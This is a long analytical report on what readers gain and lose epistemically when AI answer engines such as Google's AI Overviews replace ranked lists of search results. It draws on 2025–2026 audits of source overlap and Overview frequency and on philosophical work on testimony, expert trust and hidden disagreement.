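# What Is Lost Epistemically When Answer Engines Replace Lists of Sources

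## From a list of pages to one written answer

A web search engine looks up a question or a few keywords in an index of pages gathered from the web and returns a results list of ranked links, each with a title and a short extract. The reader picks a link, reads the page, and perhaps goes back to pick another. An answer engine retrieves pages for the question, passes text from them to a language model (a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce prose), and returns one written answer, usually with links to some of the pages. Google, which runs the dominant search engine, has placed such answers on its results page since 2024, and chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT give them to people who never see a results page. Philosophers call questions about knowledge and its grounds epistemic. The epistemic question here is whether people know more or less, and on better or worse grounds,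 when they read one answer instead of choosing among sources.

### How much choosing each product leaves

A results list leaves the reader the most choice, but the search engine still limits the options. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) compared Google's results list with two of its answer engines on 11,500 queries. The first page of the list held 8.75 links on average, and the paper cites earlier research in which more than 97% of clicks fell on that first page. So readers using the list usually chose among roughly nine pages that Google had selected.

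A featured snippet is a passage that Google copies from one page and shows above the list of results as the answer. The reader can still see which page the passage came from, and the other links remain below it.

The text of an AI Overview no longer comes from a single page. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining AI Overviews*, describes it as a summary at or near the top of the results page, written by Google's Gemini models from indexed web pages, with links to sources. The results list remains below. Grossman and colleagues counted about nine sources per Overview, of which Google shows three automatically; the reader has to click to see the others. Users don't have to ask for an Overview, but to avoid one they need to know a method such as adding "-AI" to the query or switching to the "Web" tab.

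AI Mode, Google's conversational search, returns a generated answer instead of a list of results and lets the reader ask follow-up questions. The reader is left to choose whether to open any of the accompanying links.

A chatbot with search, such as ChatGPT or Google's Gemini app, is the furthest from a list of pages, because the model may write an answer without retrieving any page. When Grossman and colleagues ran their queries through a Gemini model with Google Search switched on, 121 of the answers had no sources. In some cases this was harmless, as with a request for the letters of the English alphabet, one of their examples.

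AI Overviews, AI Mode and chatbots with search are all answer engines as this report uses the term. Their precursor, the featured snippet, also gives one answer, but without synthesis, the step where a model combines several pages into one text.

### One question, step by step

Suppose someone asks Google whether standing desks help with back pain. Google's *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features*, a document for website owners, describes what happens next. Schwartz (2026) reproduced its main steps on 24 November in *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews*.

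The process starts with an ordinary search. Google's ranking system returns results for the question, the system checks that they are relevant, and the model bases the overview on snippets from those pages. Google describes this input as snippets rather than whole pages.

The model may then run related searches of its own, which Google calls "query fan-out". In the standing desk example, it might search for clinical trials, medical guidelines on back pain, and the harms of standing all day. Each search returns its own ranked list of pages, which the reader does not see.

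Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, found that 29.8% of the web domains cited in AI Overviews did not appear on the first page of results for the same query. They infer that Google selects sources for Overviews by a separate mechanism from its ranking. That may be so, but fan-out probably explains the finding, because a page can rank very well for a search that only the model ran. Grossman and colleagues found a similar gap for individual pages. On average, only 18% of the pages that either the Overview or the list returned for a query were in both.

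The model then writes a response, which Google says it "grounds" in the web results it has found. Suppose one trial of standing desks found relief and another found none. Both trials could appear on a results list, and the reader would have to decide what to make of them. In the written answer, the model's text determines how much space each trial gets, how firmly the conclusion is stated, and whether the second trial appears at all.

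Google then attaches links to pages that support the information in the response, a step it calls corroboration. On this description, a page that contradicts the answer would get a link only if the answer itself mentions the disagreement. Auditors have tested whether the linked pages actually support the text.

Last, Google decides which supporting links to display and how. It says its systems weigh relevance and quality against a clear layout and a diverse set of sources. The document also describes checks that run before the response appears.

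The same question can produce different answers from one run to the next, and a reader sees only one of them, with no sign of the others. Grossman and colleagues ran 100 queries twice at the same time, from the same place and type of device. The two runs shared 66% of their sources for AI Overviews and 78% for the results list. Trivial edits to a query, such as "what's" for "what is", reduced the overlap more for Overviews than for the list. On a scale from 0 to 1 that gives more weight to top-ranked sources, overlap fell from 0.69 to 0.49 for Overviews and from 0.86 to 0.74 for the list. When the sources changed more, the wording tended to change more too.

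Engineers call the general technique retrieval-augmented generation, and chatbots with search use versions of it.

### From direct answers to the redesign of 2026

Search engines were answering some questions themselves long before language models could write. They showed the weather, did sums and converted currencies. In 2012 Google added the Knowledge Graph, a database of facts about people, places and things, which it used to display answers such as a birth date or the height of a mountain. Featured snippets followed in 2014. They showed a passage from a web page, so they could answer questions whose answers were in no database, but they relied on whatever that page said. Researchers later used snippets in experiments on how a single prominent answer affects people's beliefs.

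Donald Metzler and three colleagues at Google proposed a more radical idea in *Rethinking Search* (2021). They observed that people with a question would like to consult an expert, while a search engine only refers them to documents. Language models could already write fluent answers, but they made things up and could not point to evidence. The paper proposed replacing the separate index and ranking with a single model that would hold the contents of the documents and answer from them as an expert would, with references. Chirag Shah and Emily Bender published a well-known criticism of the proposal. Google eventually built only part of it. Its model writes expert-like prose, but still relies on a separate index and ranking to supply the material.

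AI Overviews reached the general public in the United States in May 2024. Within weeks, Google (2024) acknowledged that "odd and erroneous overviews" had appeared on social media, along with many faked screenshots. The technology news site 9to5Google reported that Google responded by drawing less on satire, humour and potentially misleading user-generated content, and by adding restrictions on when an Overview would appear. Google also said it aimed not to show Overviews for hard news, which matters for the figures below. The feature then spread from seven countries in 2024 to 229 in 2025, according to earlier research that Xu and colleagues cite. AI Mode was still an experiment in 2025, as the title of Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* indicates, and Google expanded it globally that October.

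The redesign of May 2026 joined the two products. In July, Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, told investors that Google had "brought together AI Overviews and AI Mode into one seamless Search experience" (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*). The combined product became the standard one, but later statements suggest that AI Mode did not replace the results list for every query, and that not every query gets an Overview. *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search* (Kanchwala) reports that in October Pichai was still contrasting AI Mode with traditional searches, and said that AI Mode queries were about three times longer. Google's November document still describes the AI Overview as something its systems build for a web search out of ranked results.

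Users might have resisted a conversational default. In a field experiment early in 2026, Agarwal and Sen (*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, 2026) sent one group of participants to AI Mode for all their searches. Many dropped out, and many others tried to get around the redirection with rival browser extensions.

### How many people, and how often

The audience is very large by any count. Google reported more than 2 billion monthly users of AI Overviews in July 2025, and PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever* gives the company's 2026 figure as more than 2.5 billion. Pichai put AI Mode above 1 billion monthly users in July 2026. Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026) reports that the Gemini app passed the same mark in October 2026. Grossman and colleagues cite industry reports that ChatGPT receives more search queries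 a day than Bing, the second most popular search engine. They add that if AI Overviews appeared on half of Google's searches, those searches alone would be more than eleven times Bing's daily volume. These totals do not all measure the same thing, because people open ChatGPT or the Gemini app on purpose, whereas a person can become a user of AI Overviews just by running a search.

How often an Overview appears is less certain. According to Common Sense Media's *Google Search*, a 2026 safety assessment by a children's media organisation, generative AI appears at the top of the results for most queries in the United States. Researchers who counted got very different numbers. The lowest figure for ordinary use comes from *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), which tracked what a panel of real users did on Google.

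| Who counted | Which searches | When | Share with an AI Overview |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grossman and colleagues | Queries on 863 trending topics | December 2025 | 8.1% |
| Xu and colleagues | 55,393 trending queries | March–April 2026 | 13.7% |
| *Investigating Click Behaviors* | All Google searches by a panel of users | Probably March 2025 | 18% |
| Agarwal and Sen | Searches by US users of Chrome on desktop computers | January–February 2026 | 42% |
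| Grossman and colleagues | 5,000 queries from a public collection of real users' searches | December 2025 | 51.5% |

Most of the spread comes from the choice of queries. Using the same method in the same month, Grossman and colleagues got 51.5% for everyday queries and 8.1% for trending ones. The 8.1% is close to what Xu and colleagues found for trending queries.

Trending queries are an unusual sample of searches. Just over half of those that Xu and colleagues collected were about sports, and these drew an Overview 9.8% of the time. About 41% of all the collected queries were two words long. Two-word queries drew an Overview 3.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% for queries of six words or more. Only about 8% of the collected queries were questions, which drew an Overview 64.7% of the time, compared with 9.5% for all other queries.

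That last gap seems to depend more on what people want to find out than on how they phrase it. When Grossman and colleagues stripped 1,000 questions to keywords, so that "when was the first cell phone call made" became "first cell phone call", the share that drew an Overview fell only from 86.2% to 76.5%. The age of the subject also seems to matter. Topics that had begun trending within the past five days drew an Overview 4.8% of the time, compared with 12.7% for older ones, which is roughly what Google's stated aim of avoiding hard news would produce.

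Both the 18% and the 42% count searches that people really made, so the difference between them needs another explanation, most likely timing. The Pew Research Center had published the same 18% in July 2025, for searches made that March, and Google was extending the feature in the months between the two measurements. The participants also differed. Agarwal and Sen recruited 1,065 people through Prolific, a website where people are paid to take part in research, and kept only active desktop users of Chrome and Google. Their 42% is still the best available estimate of how often Americans saw the feature when searching on desktop computers in early 2026. All five figures predate the May redesign.

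The two audits found Overviews at very different rates on political queries, but they tested different kinds of query. Xu and colleagues found Overviews on 7.5% of political queries and 9.6% of queries about law and government, and they suspect undisclosed editorial discretion. They used whatever political terms were trending, which would mostly be short and tied to the news. Grossman and colleagues found Overviews on 93.8% of their political queries. They asked "What is the politician [NAME] known for?" about every member of the US Congress and every runner-up in the last election. That is a full question with a settled, biographical answer that has little to do with breaking news.

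Neither number isolates how Google treats politics. The 7.5% is a raw rate, not adjusted for length or freshness, and sports, travel and climate queries scored nearly as low. The 93.8% is close to the rate for other full questions in the same audit, where explanation requests taken from a Reddit forum drew an Overview 94.6% of the time. Google may well hold Overviews back from political news, but it clearly showed them for questions about politicians, which a voter looking up a candidate is likely to type.

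### The charges against the single answer

Critics of answer engines complain about copyright and lost advertising, among other things. Three of their complaints concern what people can know. To assess these, we have to compare answer engines with how people actually used results lists. People seldom opened every link and weighed the sources.

One criticism of generated answers is that they hide disagreement. Someone who skims a list of search results about standing desks may notice from the titles alone that experts disagree, but a reader of a generated answer learns this only if the answer mentions it.

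Answer engines also concentrate influence over belief in a few models. Thousands of publishers write the pages, but a handful of companies run the models that turn them into answers, so a slant or an error in one model could reach a very large number of people at once. Google's ranking already had great power over what people read, so the question is how much more power a company gains by also writing the answer.

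The remaining charge is that manipulators have more to gain from answer engines than from lists. A false page in third place on a list misleads the people who open it. If its claim gets into the written answer, it reaches everyone who reads the answer, including those who would never have opened the page. Grossman and colleagues found a small example that seems to have involved no manipulation. Hours before a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua, they searched for who had won, and the AI Overview named Paul the winner. It cited several sources, but only one, a Facebook post from a satirical sports account, contained the claim.

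## What a reader can judge from a list and from an answer

Readers of the AI Overview about the boxing match had to take the result on trust unless they opened the links below it, where they could have found out that it came from a satirical account. Philosophers call believing something because someone says so relying on testimony, and most of what people learn from the web is testimony of some kind. It is less clear whether the testimony is that of the people who wrote the pages or that of the search engine that picked them out, which determines whose reliability a reader has to judge.

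### Instrument, surrogate expert or testifier

On the simplest view, a search engine is an instrument, like a library catalogue. It filters pages for relevance, and whatever the reader then learns comes from the people who wrote those pages. *Search Engines, White Ignorance, and the Social Epistemology of Technology* credits this view to the philosopher Jessie Munton and contrasts it with the view that a search engine is a source of testimony. The philosophers Gunn and Lynch made a similar distinction. They compared consulting Google to asking someone whom to ask, and held that the testimony comes from whoever produced the content. Narayanan and De Cremer (2022), in *"Google Told Me So!"*, object that this leaves out the ranking. They imagine a site, Xoogle, that sends each visitor to a random page. Xoogle's visitors depend on whoever wrote the page just as much as Google's users do, yet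 it would be odd to say that the two sites play the same part in what people come to believe.

Thomas Simpson argued in 2012 that a search engine plays the role of a "surrogate expert". De Villiers-Botha, in *Re-assessing Google as Epistemic Tool in the Age of Personalisation*, explains the idea by distinguishing a shallow expert, who can say whether a claim is true, from a deep expert, who also knows the surrounding field and can point to other relevant and reliable sources. Someone who searches for a topic, with no particular page in mind, uses the search engine in place of a deep expert, as an adviser on what to read.

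Simpson proposed three tests for such an adviser. Timeliness is how quickly a user finds a relevant link. Authority prioritisation is whether reliable sources rank above pages that merely seem relevant. Objectivity is whether the order of the results reflects a defensible judgement of each result's relevance. To illustrate a failure of objectivity, he describes a search for important philosophers that returns only accurate pages but puts German philosophers at the top, French ones at the bottom and everyone else in between. Few people read past the first results, so a careful reader could form only true beliefs about individual philosophers and still get the impression that France has produced none of importance.

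An answer engine does very well on timeliness because the reader doesn't have to find a link. On authority, the ranking still selects pages, but the model then weights them in its answer, and the reader cannot see that weighting. An answer could be more or less objective than a list. A model that has retrieved pages on all three groups can name philosophers from each in one paragraph, which a badly ordered list cannot do in its first nine links. But if the model leaves out the French, a reader who sees only the answer cannot find them further down a list. That loss is small in practice, since hardly anyone clicked past the first page.

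Simpson's surrogate expert gives advice about sources and leaves those sources to answer the question. A commentary on his article, the Institute of Network Cultures' *Evaluating Google as an Epistemic Tool*, insists that a search engine can testify only that someone counts as a good informant. Elgesem, in *Search engines and the public use of reason*, similarly treats a search engine as testifying about which information is most relevant to a query. This description fits a results list but not an AI Overview, whose text itself makes statements about standing desks and back pain.

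Narayanan and De Cremer argue that even with lists, people treat a search engine as if it asserted whatever the top results say. In their example, Betty asks her friend Ashish, whom she trusts on the subject, whether climate change is real. Without comment, he hands her a set of articles in the order he thinks most useful. She reads the first few and believes them. Ashish has asserted nothing, but his ordering has shaped her beliefs. A Google user who opens the first couple of links is in much the same position. Narayanan and De Cremer call this "bent testimony", the philosopher Regina Rini's term for sharing news stories on social media. The testimony is bent because nobody has settled whether recommending a page amounts to endorsing its claims. Google's own accounts of its ranking do not settle this, since some emphasize relevance and usefulness and others trustworthy content.

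A written answer such as "Standing desks can ease back pain" has the form of an assertion, so the reader does not have to infer the claim from the order of a list. Some philosophers hold that only a being with beliefs and intentions can testify. Narayanan and De Cremer reply with cases adapted from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, in which pupils learn the theory of evolution from a teacher who privately rejects it, and a passer-by learns from a remark meant for someone else. A reader who believes a sentence because it appears in the answer relies on the system that produced it, whether or not that system can testify in the full sense.

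A quick answer that cites good authorities will satisfy most users. Munton (2022) argues in *Answering machines* that some epistemic norms also apply to search engines, whatever their users want, and that these are distinct from moral and political norms. Search engines make some information easier to reach than other information, which affects the categories people think in and the questions they can imagine asking. Suppose everyone who asks about standing desks gets a good answer about posture. They may all be content, but they might gradually become less likely to consider that the real trouble is keeping still, at any kind of desk. If Munton is right, surveys in which people say they like direct answers cannot show that the answers leave them better informed.

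### What a novice can go by

People have to rely on testimony, so their grounds for relying on one source over another matter. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice who cannot settle a dispute in some field could reasonably decide which of two experts to believe, and he lists five kinds of evidence the novice could use.

The novice can listen to the arguments. Goldman calls many of an expert's premises esoteric, meaning that people outside the field cannot check them. But if one expert rebuts every objection while the other leaves objections unanswered, a novice may take this as a sign that the first has greater expertise. Goldman warns that quick, smooth replies are weak evidence of expertise, because a well-coached witness can give them too. The novice can also count how many other experts agree with each one and look at third-party appraisals, including degrees and accreditations.

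Interests and biases are often the easiest thing to find out. Goldman cites a finding that 38% of studies of new cancer drugs funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. He suggests that a track record may be the best evidence. Novices can use one because claims they can't check at first can become easy to check later. In 2000 an ordinary person could only guess whether Santa Fe would have a solar eclipse on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to look up and see.

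Here is how much of this evidence each format leaves to a reader.

| Kind of evidence | Results list | Answer with links | Answer without links |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arguments | In full on the pages, for those who open them | The model's paraphrase, with the originals a click away | The model's paraphrase |
| Agreement of other experts | Titles and extracts that agree or clash | Number of links, and any statement about consensus | Any statement about consensus |
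| Appraisals and credentials | Site names, and authors once a page is open | The same, for those who look at the links | Only what the text mentions |
| Interests and biases | Name of the publisher, visible before the claim | Name of the publisher, usually after the claim | Only what the text mentions |
| Track record | Past experience of the site | Past experience of the site and of the answer engine | Past experience of the answer engine |

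An answer with links keeps much of what a list offers, but the reader sees the claim before its source. On a list, the reader sees the site's name first and decides partly from that whether to read the page. In an answer, a sentence from a desk manufacturer's blog and one from a medical guideline sound alike, because the same model has rewritten both.

With a chatbot, unlike a list, a reader can ask for the best objection to what it has just written, then for the reply to that objection, and so get further into the arguments than most people would by opening pages. But this exchange does not give the reader Goldman's sign of superior expertise, because one model writes both sides, and it writes fluently whether the conclusion is true or false.

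An answer engine also has a track record, and regular users can check some of its answers, such as opening hours or football scores. This record is weaker evidence than it seems, because accuracy about opening hours is a poor guide to accuracy about back pain, and companies often replace their models. Grossman and colleagues also found that the sources can change between two runs of the same query, so a good answer yesterday doesn't fully show how reliable the engine is today.

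### When three sources agree

Agreement is the easiest of these signs to see on a screen and probably the easiest to misread. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, so the agreement of even a thousand followers adds no evidence beyond the guru's own word. A second person's agreement adds weight only if that person is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong. Goldman calls someone who fails this condition a "non-discriminating reflector".

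Suppose a reader starts with no view on whether standing desks help, so the odds are 1 to 1, and suppose each source gets questions like this right 70% of the time. One source that says yes multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, which raises the reader's confidence to 70%. Three independent sources that all say yes multiply the odds by 7/3 three times, which makes them 343 to 27, a confidence of about 93%. If the second and third sources merely copied the first, they would have said yes whether the first was right or wrong, so they leave the odds unchanged and the reader's confidence should stay at 70%.

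Most real cases lie between full independence and plain copying. If each of the two later writers has an even chance of copying the first page and otherwise judges independently, the right confidence is about 80%. If a reader instead thinks, before seeing that the three pages agree, that they are equally likely to be fully independent or plain copies, the right confidence after seeing them agree is about 76%. This is closer to the figure for copies because the agreement is itself some evidence of copying. Copies always agree, while three independent sources of this quality all agree only 37% of the time.

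Coady, in *When experts disagree*, denies that the principle behind Goldman's argument holds in general, and says that the formal proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. The principle is open to doubt where people choose whom to follow, because a follower may have picked the guru with care, and that choice would carry some information. It is hard to see how the same could be true of a page that automatically reprints a press release.

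A reader who sees three citations after a sentence cannot tell which of these cases holds, so the right confidence could be 70%, 93% or something between. A results list was somewhat better, because a reader could notice copying when three extracts contained the same sentence. An answer engine removes that clue by stating the shared claim once in new words and attaching three links. But if three health sites had each rewritten the findings of one trial, their extracts would have looked independent in a list too. The reader would have had to open the pages and follow their references, which a reader of a linked answer can also do.

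Answer engines add a selection problem. Google says the links it attaches to a response go to pages that support it, so a reader who sees three citations can't tell whether other pages contradicted the response. Suppose two more independent sources of the same quality did. They would cancel out two of the three supporting sources, and the reader's confidence should drop from 93% to 70%.

### The case that readers are worse off

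Two papers argued against direct answers before AI Overviews existed. In *The dilemma of the direct answer*, Potthast, Hagen and Stein (2021) argue that replacing results lists with direct answers, which users apparently prefer, has greater drawbacks than one might expect, both for users and for the people who build search engines. The "dilemma" is the trade-off between that preference and these drawbacks.

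In *Situating Search*, Shah and Bender (2022) criticise Google's proposal to replace the index with a model and describe what users would lose. They imagine a tenant who asks who can help prevent an eviction. The matching pages come from state and local governments, religious and secular charities, and predatory organisations. A list lets the tenant see that range and learn what is available, whereas a synthesised answer hides that range. In another example, someone in the United States asks for the number of a 24-hour advice nurse, unaware that the right number depends on their hospital or insurance plan. The web addresses on a list at least give that person a chance to notice. Shah and Bender want search systems to let readers compare sources, and they ask where the "toe-holds" are in a single answer for a reader who wants to know where it came from.

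The nurse example is out of date. Shah and Bender worried that a model might produce a phone number found in no document, but answer engines now retrieve pages first, and a good answer would mention that the number depends on the insurer. The eviction example still works, because an answer that recommends two charities leaves the tenant unaware of the rest. But a tenant with a court date on Monday might be safer with those two names than with a list that includes the predators.

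Put as an argument, the case looks like this:

1. To believe a source reasonably on a matter they cannot check, readers need evidence about that source.
2. Results lists gave readers this evidence.
3. Answer engines take it away.
4. So readers of answers are in a worse position than readers of lists.

Not all philosophers think readers need such evidence. Goldman discusses Tyler Burge's view that people may accept what someone presents as true if they understand it and have no stronger reason to reject it. On that view, a person who looks up the height of a mountain needs only the answer. Goldman doesn't settle whether Burge's principle is right, but points out that it doesn't help when two sources contradict each other, since nobody can accept both. Contrary evidence can also take away the reader's justification for accepting a claim. If your eyes are closed, you may believe a man who is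 describing the passing cars, until you open them and see that he is wearing a blindfold. Anyone who knows that answer engines have repeated satire as fact has a similar reason to doubt their answers. So readers do need evidence about sources when a question is contested or a mistake would have serious consequences, but probably not when they look up the height of a mountain.

Lists supplied only part of the evidence. Narayanan and De Cremer compare a results page to a translucent box that a friend says contains a beetle. You can see something small and dark moving inside, which is enough to rule out a butterfly but not to confirm a beetle. Similarly, site names and extracts let a reader reject obvious rubbish, but a reader choosing between two plausible pages on an unfamiliar subject falls back on the ranking. Cardiff University's *Online illusions of understanding* notes that most ways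 of checking information, such as tracing sources or finding independent verification, require prior knowledge and skill, and de Villiers-Botha adds that the average user may not even realise that checking is necessary. Shah and Bender concede that lists put misinformation beside credible sources, and that a page of results confirming a stereotype can leave people thinking that this is just how the world is.

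Only an answer without links takes the evidence away. An answer with links makes the evidence less prominent, but it can also add evidence that the extracts on a list rarely contain, for instance that most guidelines advise against something, or that a desk manufacturer paid for the trial. Readers get this added information only from the answer engine, so they may have to take facts about the sources on trust too, whereas on a list they could see for themselves that a page belonged to a manufacturer.

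### Whether laypeople should judge sources at all

Even if answer engines removed evidence that readers once had, readers would not necessarily be worse off, because they may have used that evidence badly. In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, Levy (2024) agrees that Goldman's five kinds of evidence separate good experts from bad ones, but argues that novices cannot use them as Goldman hopes because applying them takes expertise.

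In a debate, a well-prepared industry advocate will seem more convincing than a genuine expert who debates poorly. Agreement among experts counts as evidence only if they are suitably independent, but scientists properly rely on one another all the time, and only someone in the field can tell when they do so too much. In long-running disputes, both sides have credentials, and a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences supported the campaigns to cast doubt on established science. Both sides also accuse each other of having financial motives. Track records are little help when the experts themselves can't agree on what happened, and Levy points out that they still dispute how the 2008 recession affected mortality. He compares a novice who weighs rival experts to an "epistemic trespasser", an expert in one field who judges a question in another. Trespassers are usually unreliable,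 and a novice has even less knowledge to draw on.

Levy's subject is expert testimony in general, but his argument is a serious challenge to anyone who regrets the loss of the results list. Suppose an answer engine gets a yes-or-no medical question right 85% of the time, and a reader working alone from nine links gets it right 60% of the time. If their errors are independent, the engine is right in about 79% of the cases where they disagree. A reader who overrules it after comparing sources will usually replace a true belief with a false one. These figures are invented, and a well-informed patient might beat the engine on their own illness, but a gap of this size is plausible for a layperson on an unfamiliar subject.

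How far this supports deferring to an answer engine depends on how reliable the engine is, which only measurement can establish. Levy's own account also complicates the case for deferring, because he thinks that people use credentials and reputations to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts their national health service will trust a new claim that carries its name. They need no expertise to do this, but they do need to see the name. When an answer has no links and names no sources, a reader can extend only their trust in Google or OpenAI. So the argument that most favours the single answer is also a good reason to display its sources prominently.

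Goldman ended his article by asking what kinds of intermediary could make the public's reliance on experts less blind. Levy suggests changing people's surroundings so that the signs of trustworthiness match reliability, for example by giving reliable news sources a wider reach and making genuine experts more visible than charlatans. An answer engine that drew on clinical guidelines and ignored desk sellers' blogs would do some of this. But Levy says such changes must not give governments or corporations inordinate power, and that condition is hard for answer engines to meet because a few very large companies control them.

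Deferring to experts works best when they have an answer to give. Shah and Bender mention someone who wants to buy the best mattress but doesn't know what a mattress should cost or which features matter. No expert can say which is best until the shopper knows more about their own preferences, and browsing a varied list is one way to learn them. The tenant facing eviction is in a similar position. Even if readers judge experts as poorly as Levy says, there is still a case for letting them compare sources on questions like these.

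Readers also find it difficult to defer sensibly when experts disagree, because they first have to know about the disagreement. Goldman's novice had the advantage of hearing from two experts.

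## When an answer hides disagreement

An answer hides a disagreement when informed people disagree about the question but someone who reads the answer with ordinary care can't tell. Every sentence in such an answer may be true, and every link may lead to a supporting page.

### Missing disputes and false ones

Suppose two decent trials found that standing desks relieve back pain, a third found no effect, and a clinical guideline advises against relying on them. An answer might leave out the third trial and the guideline. It might mention them but give them too little weight, with two paragraphs on relief and a final clause saying that results vary. Or it might present the dispute as a consensus by saying, "Research suggests that standing desks can modestly ease back pain." This reads like a settled finding, but it appears in none of the four sources.

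Lists of search results also leave pages out, and a page in ninth place gets very little attention. But a list only copies titles and extracts, so it can't merge opposing pages into one agreed statement, as a synthesized answer can.

Following the links may not reveal the disagreement. Potthast (2025) points out in *About Authenticity in Information Retrieval* that a citation often does not make clear which sources the system discarded in favour of the cited one.

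The opposite mistake, false balance, makes a settled question look open. An engine that reported a debate whenever the pages it retrieved conflicted would often make this mistake, because pages conflict for many reasons besides disagreement. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) sorts such conflicts by cause and proposes a suitable response to each.

| Why the pages conflict | Example | Fitting answer |
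| --- | --- | --- |
| They cover different cases or senses of the question | Is public transportation faster than driving in cities? | Combine the partial answers without presenting a debate |
| Opinions or research findings clash | Is fasting beneficial for people with diabetes? | Set out the different views neutrally |
| Some pages are out of date | How many countries have recognized same-sex marriage? | Give the latest figure |
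| Some pages are wrong | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? | Ignore the wrong pages |

This section counts only clashes of opinions or findings as disagreements. Cattan and colleagues drew 458 queries from collections known to produce conflicts, and expert annotators classified the search results for each query. The results conflicted for 297 queries, but opinions or findings clashed for only 115 of them. An engine that presented every conflict as a debate would have been wrong about 182 of the 297, though the mix may be different among ordinary searches.

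### What a reader gets wrong without it

Disagreement among informed people is higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how good one's evidence or judgement is. The trials are evidence about standing desks. If competent physiotherapists have read the same trials and still disagree, their disagreement suggests that people can't very reliably draw the right conclusion from them, though it adds nothing to the facts about backs.

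In a well-known example from the philosopher David Christensen, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic work out their shares of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45. The disagreement gives each friend a reason to be less sure, even though neither has learned anything new about the bill. Some philosophers think each friend should give the other's answer as much weight as their own, while others think the friend who did the sum correctly may stick with the result.

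This dispute hardly affects the reader of an answer engine, who has no calculation of their own to stick with. That reader is more like a third diner who hears only one of the two figures, $43. If $43 is correct, the third diner has a true belief but is much too confident in it. Someone who had heard both figures would have checked the bill.

Too much confidence can lead to a bad decision even when the belief is true. Suppose a standing desk costs $400 and relief from back pain would be worth $500 to the buyer. A reader who is 95% sure that the desk will work expects a benefit worth $475 and buys it. If the evidence justifies only 65% confidence, the expected benefit is $325, and buying the desk is a poor bet even if it turns out to work. Readers who believe that the question is settled are also likely to misread later news. They may take the next unfavourable trial as a scandal or a reversal,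 when they should have expected such results.

Readers can lower their confidence in response to this kind of evidence without deciding which side is right, so it is less vulnerable to Levy's argument that novices are bad at judging between experts. But they do need to know whether the people who disagree are informed. If the only dissenters are desk manufacturers, or a campaign to create doubt, their disagreement should count for little. A good answer would therefore mention both that people disagree and who they are.

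### Counting distinct claims

One way to test whether views go missing is to count the different claims models make about a topic. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025) measures epistemic diversity, the variety of claims about the world in a set of texts.

They first gave 27 models 200 differently worded prompts, such as a request for an essay, on each of 155 topics, including democracy, the Berlin Wall and K-pop. This produced 1.7 million responses. A language model then split the responses into about 70 million individual claims, and a smaller model grouped claims that meant the same thing, counting two as equivalent if each followed from the other.

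The last step turns the sizes of the groups into one number:

D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of claims in group i. The part inside the brackets is the entropy, which is higher when the claims are spread more evenly over more groups. Its exponential is the effective number of claims. Ecologists use the same measure to count species.

Suppose a model's answers on a topic are split among three different claims, with shares of 50%, 30% and 20%. The entropy is 0.347 + 0.361 + 0.322 = 1.03, and the exponential of that, the effective number of claims, is about 2.8. Equal shares would give exactly 3. If the shares are instead 90%, 5% and 5%, the entropy is only 0.39 and the effective number is about 1.5, because users get the same claim 90% of the time.

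The measure has to allow for claims that the sample missed. A sample of a given size misses more from a varied source than from a repetitive one, because a varied source has many rare claims. The researchers used the number of groups that contained just one or two claims to estimate how much each sample had captured. For example, if 100 claims include 20 that appear once and 10 that appear twice, the sample covers about 80% of what the source would produce. They cut the samples down to equal coverage before comparing them.

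Diversity generally rose over the three years the models spanned, except in Alibaba's Qwen models. The biggest jumps between generations came with Google's Gemma 3 and OpenAI's GPT-5. Retrieval raised the average from about 940 effective claims per topic, when models answered from memory, to about 1,600, when they also received text from web pages. Larger models were less diverse than smaller ones, perhaps because they memorize more and so repeat the same material.

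Every system still scored below a baseline of web pages from a Google search. The pages contained an average of 3,110 effective claims per topic, 18.7% more than the 2,621 from GPT-5, the best model. Wright and colleagues consider this a weak baseline, because they searched only for the topic's name and couldn't fully correct for the claims their sample of pages missed.

In another way, the baseline is far too strong. It consists of up to 40 pages per topic, and hardly anyone reads 40 pages about democracy or asks a model about it in 200 different ways. The comparison suggests that a population of readers, who open different pages, would come across more claims than a population of chatbot users. It doesn't show whether one person learns of more claims from one answer or from the one or two pages they would have opened instead.

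A model can also score highly without showing any disagreement. "The Berlin Wall went up in 1961" and "the Berlin Wall fell in 1989" count as two claims, although nobody disputes either. A model can also raise its score by making things up. The rise in diversity is good news about omission, because a model that makes few distinct claims can't report many views, but it doesn't show that models have become better at telling readers who disagrees with whom.

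Part of the study bears on whose views an answer leaves out. For topics tied to eight countries, the researchers checked whether the models' claims matched Wikipedia in English or in the local language. The claims matched the English version better for five countries and the local version better for none. Someone who asks in English about another country's history is therefore more likely to get the account written by English speakers, and could miss a dispute that people there are having in their own language.

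### What happens between the sources and the answer

An answer usually includes a view only if the engine retrieves a page that contains it, and different engines retrieve very different pages. Grossman and colleagues found that, for the same query, Gemini shared 16% of its pages with Google's results list and 11% with the AI Overview, even though the Overview also runs on a Gemini model. On debate questions, such as whether the law should protect LGBT rights, the Overview and the list shared 24% of their pages, compared with 18% across all queries.

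Low overlap doesn't show that any of these products offers a narrower range of opinion. Google's and Bing's results lists overlap even less than Google's list and its Overview do. On the rank-weighted scale from 0 to 1, the two lists scored 0.14 on a sample of queries, while Google's list and its Overview scored 0.23 over the full set. People who switched search engines have always got different pages. To find out whether disagreement disappears, researchers have to trace what happens to particular views.

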